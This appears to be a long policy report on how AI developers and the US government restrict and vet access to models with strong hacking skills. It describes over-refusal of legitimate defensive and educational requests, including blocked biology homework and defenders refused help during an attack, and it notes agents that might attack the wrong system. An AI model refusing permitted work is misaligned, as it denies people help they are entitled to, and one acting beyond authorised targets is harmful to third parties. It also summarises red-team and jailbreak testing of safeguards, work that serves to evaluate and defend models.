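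Choosing which defenders get access is harder. A developer wants to help organisations whose failure would hurt many people, but many of them can't keep the model secure. A small water company, for example, may serve a whole town but have no security specialist. A powerful hacking model would probably do the company little good, and criminals could steal its account. The developer might protect the town better by giving access to the firm that writes or secures the water company's software.

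### From application to removal

A refusal can be the first sign that a user needs approval. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) recounts that on 26 September a classifier stopped Anthropic's Opus 5.5 mid-task and a weaker model took over. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user never typed can trigger them. Van de Meer applied that day and got approval.

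The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the procedure as it stood in early December. Individuals apply for themselves, while an administrator applies for an organisation. Individuals show a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model. Those who want more than the basic level of access need evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

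A criminal who steals a vetted user's account gets the same access as its owner, so applicants must meet security requirements. They need multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They must also replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December, even the basic level requires a form of authentication that a fake login page can't capture, and no longer allows long-lived keys. Anthropic's software enforces some requirements, but the company relies on the applicant's word for others, such as background checks on staff.

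Approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers independent hunting for flaws, provided the finder reports them responsibly. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. In an approved service, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client never sees the raw output. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

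Anthropic keeps records of use to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review conversations that automated monitors flag. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic retains nothing from them. This protects their confidential code, but Anthropic then can't review their past requests if it later suspects an attack. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, which could reduce this problem.

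The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove access for serving customers without approval. Above the basic level, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the extra access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group and did not take open applications at first. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced the project on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to scan their own code and open-source programs.

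Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

In June Anthropic offered places in Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were based in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity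 program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total were only 200,000, the 200 or so members would be one in a thousand. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so it couldn't take years to extend access to the remaining defenders.

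On 21 August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 for scans in Claude Security, a product for its Enterprise customers. This let it serve many more defenders without approving each one for direct access. A customer chooses a body of code, and the model returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack, because the product doesn't accept such instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert.

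That seems right, but a list of flaws is still dual-use. The product is meant for code the customer owns. Unless Anthropic checks ownership, an attacker with an Enterprise account could submit somebody else's open-source program and find its weaknesses. The attacker would still have to turn those weaknesses into a working attack, but another model might help with that.

Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. This helps defenders who have no time to learn a new tool, such as the staff of the small water company.

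### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two schemes. Glasswing gave selected organisations a Mythos model, while an earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, announced a single programme with three tiers to replace both. All three tiers include the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so they differ in which requests the safeguards allow.

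| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams that carry out authorised attacks | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| What it unblocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing attack code and offensive tools | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
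| Evidence required | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing business or team | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security required | Multi-factor authentication, short-lived keys | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
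| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at busy times | None |

A large company can give different tiers to different teams, so a developer who only checks code doesn't get the attack functions. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one can use the lower tier while the review continues. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members would move into this tier and did not need new approval for the current models.

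Anthropic continued to loosen the programme's rules after its launch. In October a security firm could apply to use the models in work for its clients, but not to build them into a product that clients operate. By early December Anthropic was also accepting applications for defensive products if customers couldn't direct the model or see its raw output. It still excluded products that let customers write their own prompts.

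On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified public-sector security teams in AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service for sensitive US government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes GovCloud as the first cloud region where approved customers could use Mythos on data covered by US arms export rules. This let agencies that had to keep their code in such a region scan it there.

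### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI took a different approach two months before Glasswing. It announced a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, alongside its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot tied extra access to a user's identity and record of trust, so that fewer automated blocks would interrupt legitimate work. Researchers who needed more access could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Approved users still could not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

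In May OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a wider programme that includes Trusted Access. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* lists three options at launch: GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attack tests. A partner programme lets approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco put OpenAI's cyber functions into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

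In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. On 10 August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers. Blue gives access to general models for reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking repairs. Red provides models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity, for use in advanced research and authorised attacks. The first new model in Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol.

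OpenAI measured how often these models completed advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into an attack or getting around a login. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
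| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On this test, Blue made almost no difference. Blue removes the external filters, so nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training. A defender who needed these functions had to get access to Red. The test doesn't cover the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for that work.

The test also doesn't measure skill. When OpenAI asked the models to find and report flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. It did better at other specialised tasks, but much of its benefit to Red users was that it would answer their requests.

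In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and reads the cookies saved by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Security testers could use the program to see what a thief might take from an employee's laptop, but a thief could also use it to steal from one. The request doesn't show who is asking, so OpenAI has to rely on its checks of the user.

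By September the general model was less of an obstacle to vetted users. In a separate test with the safeguards for approved Daybreak users, GPT-6 Astra completed most requests for proof-of-concept attacks. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth specialised security model of the year. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that a select group of Red customers would get it first and all Red customers would get it in the following weeks. OpenAI also gave more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Blue. By then Google had started its own scheme, Fairwind, which offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber safeguards.

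### Misuse by approved users

An identity check does not stop someone from stealing an approved account or an employee from abusing one. Limits on users and devices reduce how many people could do this, and monitoring may catch them. But an authorised attack test looks much like a real attack, so monitoring may not distinguish the two without information about who owns the target. For Red Team Access, Anthropic therefore requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance, though a dishonest applicant could lie about this.

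An AI agent can also attack the wrong system while its user is acting in good faith. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry both this risk and the risk of deliberate misuse. It said GPT-5.6-Cyber had played no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, but it still tightened Daybreak's rules in August. It required individual users to adopt hardware security keys from 1 September. It also urged, but did not require, customers to use a mode in which an automated reviewer checks risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the later model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set, which should help if the training works outside OpenAI's tests.

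### The cost of qualifying

Defense Access requires little more than a paid account and some work on login security. Red Team Access has stricter requirements. An in-house team needs proof of an established security programme, such as an independent audit certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It also needs certified staff, published work or a redacted test report.

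Anthropic has made it somewhat easier for small testing firms to apply for Red Team Access. A firm can apply with a single recent public credit for reporting a flaw. Without one, it can show that it has existed for a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Independent testers without a company can't apply, however skilled they are.

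A two-day wait for access is short for planned work but very long for an organisation under attack, as Hugging Face was in July when Anthropic's models refused to help. Organisations that might need the looser safeguards in an emergency would benefit from applying in advance, but those with no security staff are the least likely to think of it.

### Small maintainers

Volunteers maintain some of the most widely used open-source software, often with no budget for security. Glasswing mainly reached them through large foundations, although individual maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic scheme. They can now apply for Defense Access, but those on the cheapest paid plan have to buy extra credits to use Mythos.

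Anthropic's main response is to do more of the work for open-source maintainers. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects, starting with a few large grants. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which gives projects free periodic scans if their maintainers opt in. Each report describes a flaw, how to trigger it and a suggested fix. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that some projects had asked for all of the model's findings, including unreviewed ones. The new reports arrive faster but may contain mistakes.

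That is probably a good trade for a project with several active developers. A lone volunteer with free access to a model may still lack the time to read what it produces, and may be better off with five reports that an expert has checked than with 50 unreviewed ones.

Anthropic takes a similar approach to poorly funded infrastructure. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 8 October, supplies models, threat research and on-site engineers to those who protect power grids, water systems and transport. The program works through established security and engineering companies, starting with a small group. This is close to what a policy of differential access would mean for vital organisations that can't safely run a hacking model themselves.

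### Foreign organisations

Defenders outside the United States can apply, but they face more obstacles. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing applicants. The company considers the law where an organisation operates, the risk that somebody could divert the capability, and the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

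These concerns are reasonable, because a government that can order a local company to hand over its login could get around all of Anthropic's checks. But the rule can also exclude an honest hospital because of the country it is in, while attackers there can avoid the rule by using an open-weight model. The US government also takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, so a foreign power company has to satisfy officials who don't answer to its own government. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, including foreign ones. Some organisations it won't approve for direct access could receive scans and finished reports instead, but they would still depend on an American company.

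### Companies as gatekeepers

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before it opened applications. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* warned in June that AI companies were gaining the power to decide which defenders could use the best tools. Security vendors with early access might build products that their competitors couldn't match. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, were launch partners in Glasswing, while smaller rivals had to wait.

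OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from restricted access, so they may favour large customers over those with the greatest need. Anthropic now publishes its criteria, which makes favouritism easier to spot than it was with private invitations, but the company still interprets the criteria and can withdraw access at its discretion.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Toh and Jain go further in their September 2026 proposal, which would put regulatory bodies in charge of access to AI in general. They divide systems into three groups. Models for learning would be open to nearly everyone. Models for research and development would require registration and, as they became more capable, closer checks. Frontier models would be open only to vetted organisations,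 with records of all use.

Under the proposal, the developer would declare what a system is for and submit evidence of its safety. The regulator would assess the system's capability, its autonomy, the damage it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest result would decide the system's group, so a developer couldn't get a powerful hacking model into the open group by calling it educational. Toh and Jain accept that developers could classify their own systems faster, but no independent party would check the result. Thresholds set in law have more authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain would prefer national AI safety institutes to classify systems, using common criteria published by an international standards body.

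A regulator would have less reason than a developer to favour paying customers, and a rejected hospital might be able to challenge the decision. But the proposal mainly classifies AI systems and sets conditions for their use, so somebody would still have to check every applicant. Anthropic rebuilt its programme within six months and now aims to decide basic applications in two days, which few public agencies could match. National institutes might also put their own country's defenders first. It could work for regulators to write the criteria and hear appeals while developers process the applications, much as banks check customers under government rules.

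## How a limited public version is made from a restricted system

A developer or government can keep the full version of a system for approved users and give everyone else a weaker version. The US military did this with GPS for most of the 1990s, and Anthropic has done it with Fable and Mythos since June 2026.

### The error in the civilian GPS signal

A GPS receiver finds its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With the distances to four satellites, it can calculate where it is and correct its own clock. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's timing is off by 150 billionths of a second, the distance is wrong by 45 metres.

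Selective Availability (SA) deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal by shifting its timing by an amount that kept changing. According to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), this made a receiver's calculated position wander in random directions, up to 100 metres from the true one and occasionally further. Military receivers had secret keys that let them remove the error. GPS satellites broadcast to every receiver, so the Pentagon couldn't degrade the signal only for enemies. Anyone without a key, including American sailors and ambulance crews, got the less accurate signal.

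Once SA was off, ordinary receivers were accurate to 10 to 20 metres or better, according to the US government's page on *Selective Availability*. In *Data From the First Week*, the government compared a day of positions from a fixed station in Kentucky with SA on to a day with it off. 95% of the positions fell within a radius of 45 metres with SA on and 6.3 metres with it off.

### Correcting the error from the ground

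SA's serious weakness was that a satellite's timing error was the same for every receiver that picked up its signal. Anyone who could measure the error in one place could send nearby receivers a correction. This technique, called differential GPS, takes five steps, shown here with invented distances.

1. Surveyors establish the exact position of a reference station.
2. The station uses its own position and the satellite's to calculate the true distance between them, say 21,000,000 metres.
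3. It also measures the distance from the signal's timing, as an ordinary receiver would, and gets 21,000,045 metres. The signal is therefore 45 metres out.
4. The station broadcasts this correction by radio, along with corrections for the other satellites in view.
5. A nearby ship measures its distance from the same satellite as 21,030,045 metres and subtracts 45 to get 21,030,000. It corrects its other distances in the same way and then calculates its position.

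The station didn't need a military key, but it had to broadcast new corrections often because the error kept changing. The corrections also removed some natural errors, such as atmospheric delays, which are nearly the same for nearby receivers. Differential GPS was therefore accurate to 1 to 3 metres, and ending SA hardly changed its accuracy.

The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations for shipping, so one part of the government paid to remove an error that another part had added. An adversary could also have built its own stations, but it would have needed one fairly close to wherever it wanted the accuracy.

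### From the 1983 promise to full accuracy

In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, the Reagan administration promised civilians free use of GPS once it was ready. The promise did not cover the system's full accuracy. In 1990 the Pentagon began using Selective Availability (SA), which deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It turned SA off for a time during the Gulf War because it was short of military receivers and many troops were carrying civilian ones.

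President Clinton's directive of March 1996 aimed to encourage civilian use of GPS around the world and private investment in American GPS technology. According to Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he also committed the United States to ending Selective Availability (SA) by 2006, with annual reviews starting in 2000.

On 1 May 2000, in the first of those years, Clinton announced that SA would end at midnight. The Secretary of Defense had recommended this in coordination with other departments and the head of the CIA, and according to threat assessments, ending SA would have minimal impact on national security. Civilian demand had grown in the meantime. The White House fact sheet *President Clinton* (2000) listed more than 4 million GPS users and included a forecast that the market would double from $8 billion to over $16 billion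 in three years. Aviation Today reported that some people suspected the real purpose was to help Al Gore's presidential campaign.

The military also had a replacement for SA, having shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region. It can do this by jamming, which means transmitting radio noise to drown out the civilian signal around a battlefield, while its own forces use separate military signals. Lopez wrote in Flight International that the Pentagon could also bring back SA region by region, but according to the government's page, SA could only degrade the signal for the whole world at once. Jamming is harsher on nearby civilians, who may get no position at all, but it leaves the rest of the world with full accuracy.

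Receivers that people already owned became more accurate that night without any modification. The government could still turn SA back on, which worried civilian users. After the September 2001 attacks, it confirmed that SA had stayed off, and in 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature.

### What separates Fable from Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so any refusals that Anthropic trained into the model are in both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test of harmful requests on many subjects, from child safety to violence, in which Fable responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time and Mythos 97.1%. The trained refusals offer some protection, but they do little to separate the public version from the restricted one, and most of the difference comes from software around the model.

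On Fable, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic for signs of hacking by reading the numbers that the model computes internally. When the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a larger classifier, which is itself a language model. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. This saves money because the larger classifier reads only a fraction of the traffic.

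Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible. When the company ran ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some of the work before the safeguards blocked it.

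When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Opus 5 takes over for biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 for hacking. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Through the API, a blocked request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has set up a fallback. Rerouting makes mistaken blocks much less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

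One of Fable's original limits gave users no notice, unlike the others. When the system detected a request for help with building frontier language models, it made the model less effective. Anthropic had disclosed this in its system card, which few users would have read. Fortune (2026) reported that the company estimated the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After what Willison called a huge outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these requests fall back to Opus visibly, as with the other limits. The hidden limit was the part of Fable's design most like SA, since users got a worse result and couldn't tell by how much, though GPS users generally knew that the error was there.

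### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. The table gives the treatment that Anthropic described for Fable 5 in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
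| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to a break-in | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

The blocks in the last two rows come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A classifier can't sort every request correctly, and requests near the boundary are the hardest, so Anthropic sets the boundary to let through only requests that look very clearly safe. This blocks more of the harmful requests that look almost innocent, but it also blocks many innocent ones.

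The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as this minor kind.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, instead of holding the model back until the classifiers were more precise. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Bloomberg that the company wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could for people who didn't need its cyber skills. The choice was reasonable for most customers, but it made the first version a poor tool for security staff and biologists.

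### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and block 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches.

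The table compares this with two other invented classifiers. One has a wider safety margin, and the other is better at telling harmless requests apart from harmful ones.

| Classifier (invented) | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 999,900 | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| Wider margin: catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99.9 | 49,995 | 500 |
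| More precise: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 10 |

Per million requests, the wider margin blocks about one more harmful request and some 40,000 more harmless ones. That could easily be worth it if the harmful request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but probably isn't if it would have produced a crude phishing program already available elsewhere. The more precise classifier avoids most of the mistaken blocks without letting more harmful requests through, but it takes more research to build.

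### How much Fable 5 blocked at launch

Anthropic has not published a simple false-positive rate for Fable's classifiers. At launch it reported that fewer than 5% of sessions had at least one request fall back to Opus. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had ten requests, each with the same independent chance of falling back, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.5% of requests fell back.

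The system card also reports that Fable refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API, and 0.49% on Anthropic's website. These figures are probably a poor measure of the new classifiers, because the test also covered subjects such as self-harm and elections. Model switching was also active, so a request that Opus answered would not normally count as a refusal.

In a small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester put 120 ordinary multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight academic subjects. The system blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

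| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The exact rates are uncertain because each subject had only 15 questions, but the result fits Anthropic's account that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Despite the 5% average, the model could therefore have blocked a biology student far more often than an accountant.

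Exam questions are not much like security work, so the score of zero for computer security offers limited reassurance. CSO reported that Fable rerouted routine incident response and basic forensics tasks for Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Anthropic's July list classes incident response as benign, so these were the kind of blocks the company would want to remove.

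In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi answered complaints about the fallbacks by pointing out that the practical alternative to getting Opus only 5% of the time was getting it all the time. This is a good defence of the launch, since users lost nothing they had before. It is a weaker defence of any particular block, because Anthropic made the classifiers more precise within a few months.

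### Later changes to the cyber and biology limits

The first change made Fable stricter. Before the model returned from its withdrawal in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that had alarmed the government. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic loosened the restrictions on biology. The biology classifier is trained using written rules about which content to allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked a range of experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable could now explain a blood test or help with most homework, but it still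 passed virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

These remaining blocks are much harder to remove, because harmless and dangerous work can be the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A better classifier can learn that a question about giraffes is safe, but it can't determine from a request to grow a virus how the person will use it, so Anthropic has to check the user.

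On 1 September, Anthropic loosened the cyber limits in Fable 5.1. Anyone could now use it to look for flaws in source code, but it still blocked searches for flaws in compiled machine code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 argues that attackers more often work on compiled programs because they don't have the source. This dividing line is sensible, but it excludes defenders who want to check a commercial product whose source is private. They would have to apply for vetted access or use another tool.

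Fable 5.1 was also better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. The company still expected fewer false positives than at the launch of Fable 5, because it had improved the classifiers and changed the rules. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. As a model becomes more capable, its developer may have to keep improving the classifiers to stop the public version from becoming more restrictive.

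### How each limit fails

Differential GPS worked because the full signal was still present under the error. A station could measure the error and subtract it without knowing the military's keys, and one station could serve every receiver nearby. This kind of correction doesn't work on Fable's fallback, because an answer from Opus doesn't contain what Fable would have written. Someone who wants Fable's answer has to get past the safeguards so that Fable itself responds.

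Before the launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to try jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same protections as Fable. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Two succeeded, each at only one of the simpler tasks. But the testers couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which a determined attacker might do.

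The UK AI Security Institute got further against Fable's final safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to individual questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete one. The institute described these results as interim and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. The results suggest that the safeguards are valuable because they make misuse slow and laborious for experts, but that they don't prevent it entirely.

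Some dangerous help may also get through without breaking any rule. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests safeguards, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that its policy allowed the requests involved. None gave the testers a complete working attack from Fable alone. A capable attacker might still save time by collecting permitted pieces of an attack, and Anthropic can't block all of them without also blocking teachers and software maintainers.

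To decide which jailbreaks to fix first, Anthropic and several partners have drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

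Anthropic can respond to a jailbreak by updating the classifiers. The Pentagon had no comparable way to stop differential GPS, because any error it added to the signal would also reach the reference stations. But classifiers can't protect the model if someone steals its weights. Anthropic's June system card acknowledges that a very well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities this way.

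### Why one limit ended and the other continues

By 2000, Selective Availability was doing little for the military. Reference stations could cancel the error it added to civilian GPS signals, and the military could deny GPS in one area by jamming it. The Pentagon could therefore remove the limit and give millions of civilians a better service with little loss of security.

Anthropic doesn't have an equally easy option. Its safeguards still keep most people from using Fable's strongest hacking and biological skills, and removing those safeguards would make the skills available to everyone with an account. Vetting is its closest equivalent to jamming because it lets the company treat particular users differently. But jamming denies a service to a known area, while vetting only identifies people who have applied and passed, so the company still has to decide what to give everyone else.

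Anthropic has therefore narrowed the limit on finding flaws instead of ending it. When it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, they were still one model with different safeguards. The limit is likely to shrink further, because the July rules were meant to stop the public version from finding only those flaws that other widely available models couldn't find.

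## How the US government reviews and withdraws AI models

Anthropic designed the limits on Fable 5, but in June 2026 a US government export-control order made the model unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model, and officials mostly rely on voluntary testing and requests.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a test of cyber capability and a framework through which developers could share new models with the government.

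The test and the threshold score are both classified. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had to develop the test in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director determines whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a covered frontier model, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so the developer couldn't use it to challenge the decision.

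The test measures only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside the order's definition.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic later adopted a similar arrangement for the highest tier of its vetting programme, where US officials help review every application.

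Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners' access, though news reports often describe them as a period before release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March, officials could have it from 30 January. The public might get it on 1 March too, or months later, because the order sets no interval between the partners' access and public release.

A clause in Section 3 also bars officials from using the section to require a licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses this limit and contrasts the order with the compulsory systems of the European Union and China. However, the clause doesn't restrict the powers officials have under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce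 Department used ten days later.

To spread access, the order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry so that organisations scanning the same software for flaws could coordinate their work and the distribution of fixes.

### Testing agreements

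The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, was already testing frontier models before the order, under agreements with developers. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements with the companies to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

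CAISI can examine a model before and after its release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. The purpose is to keep refusals from hiding what a model can do.

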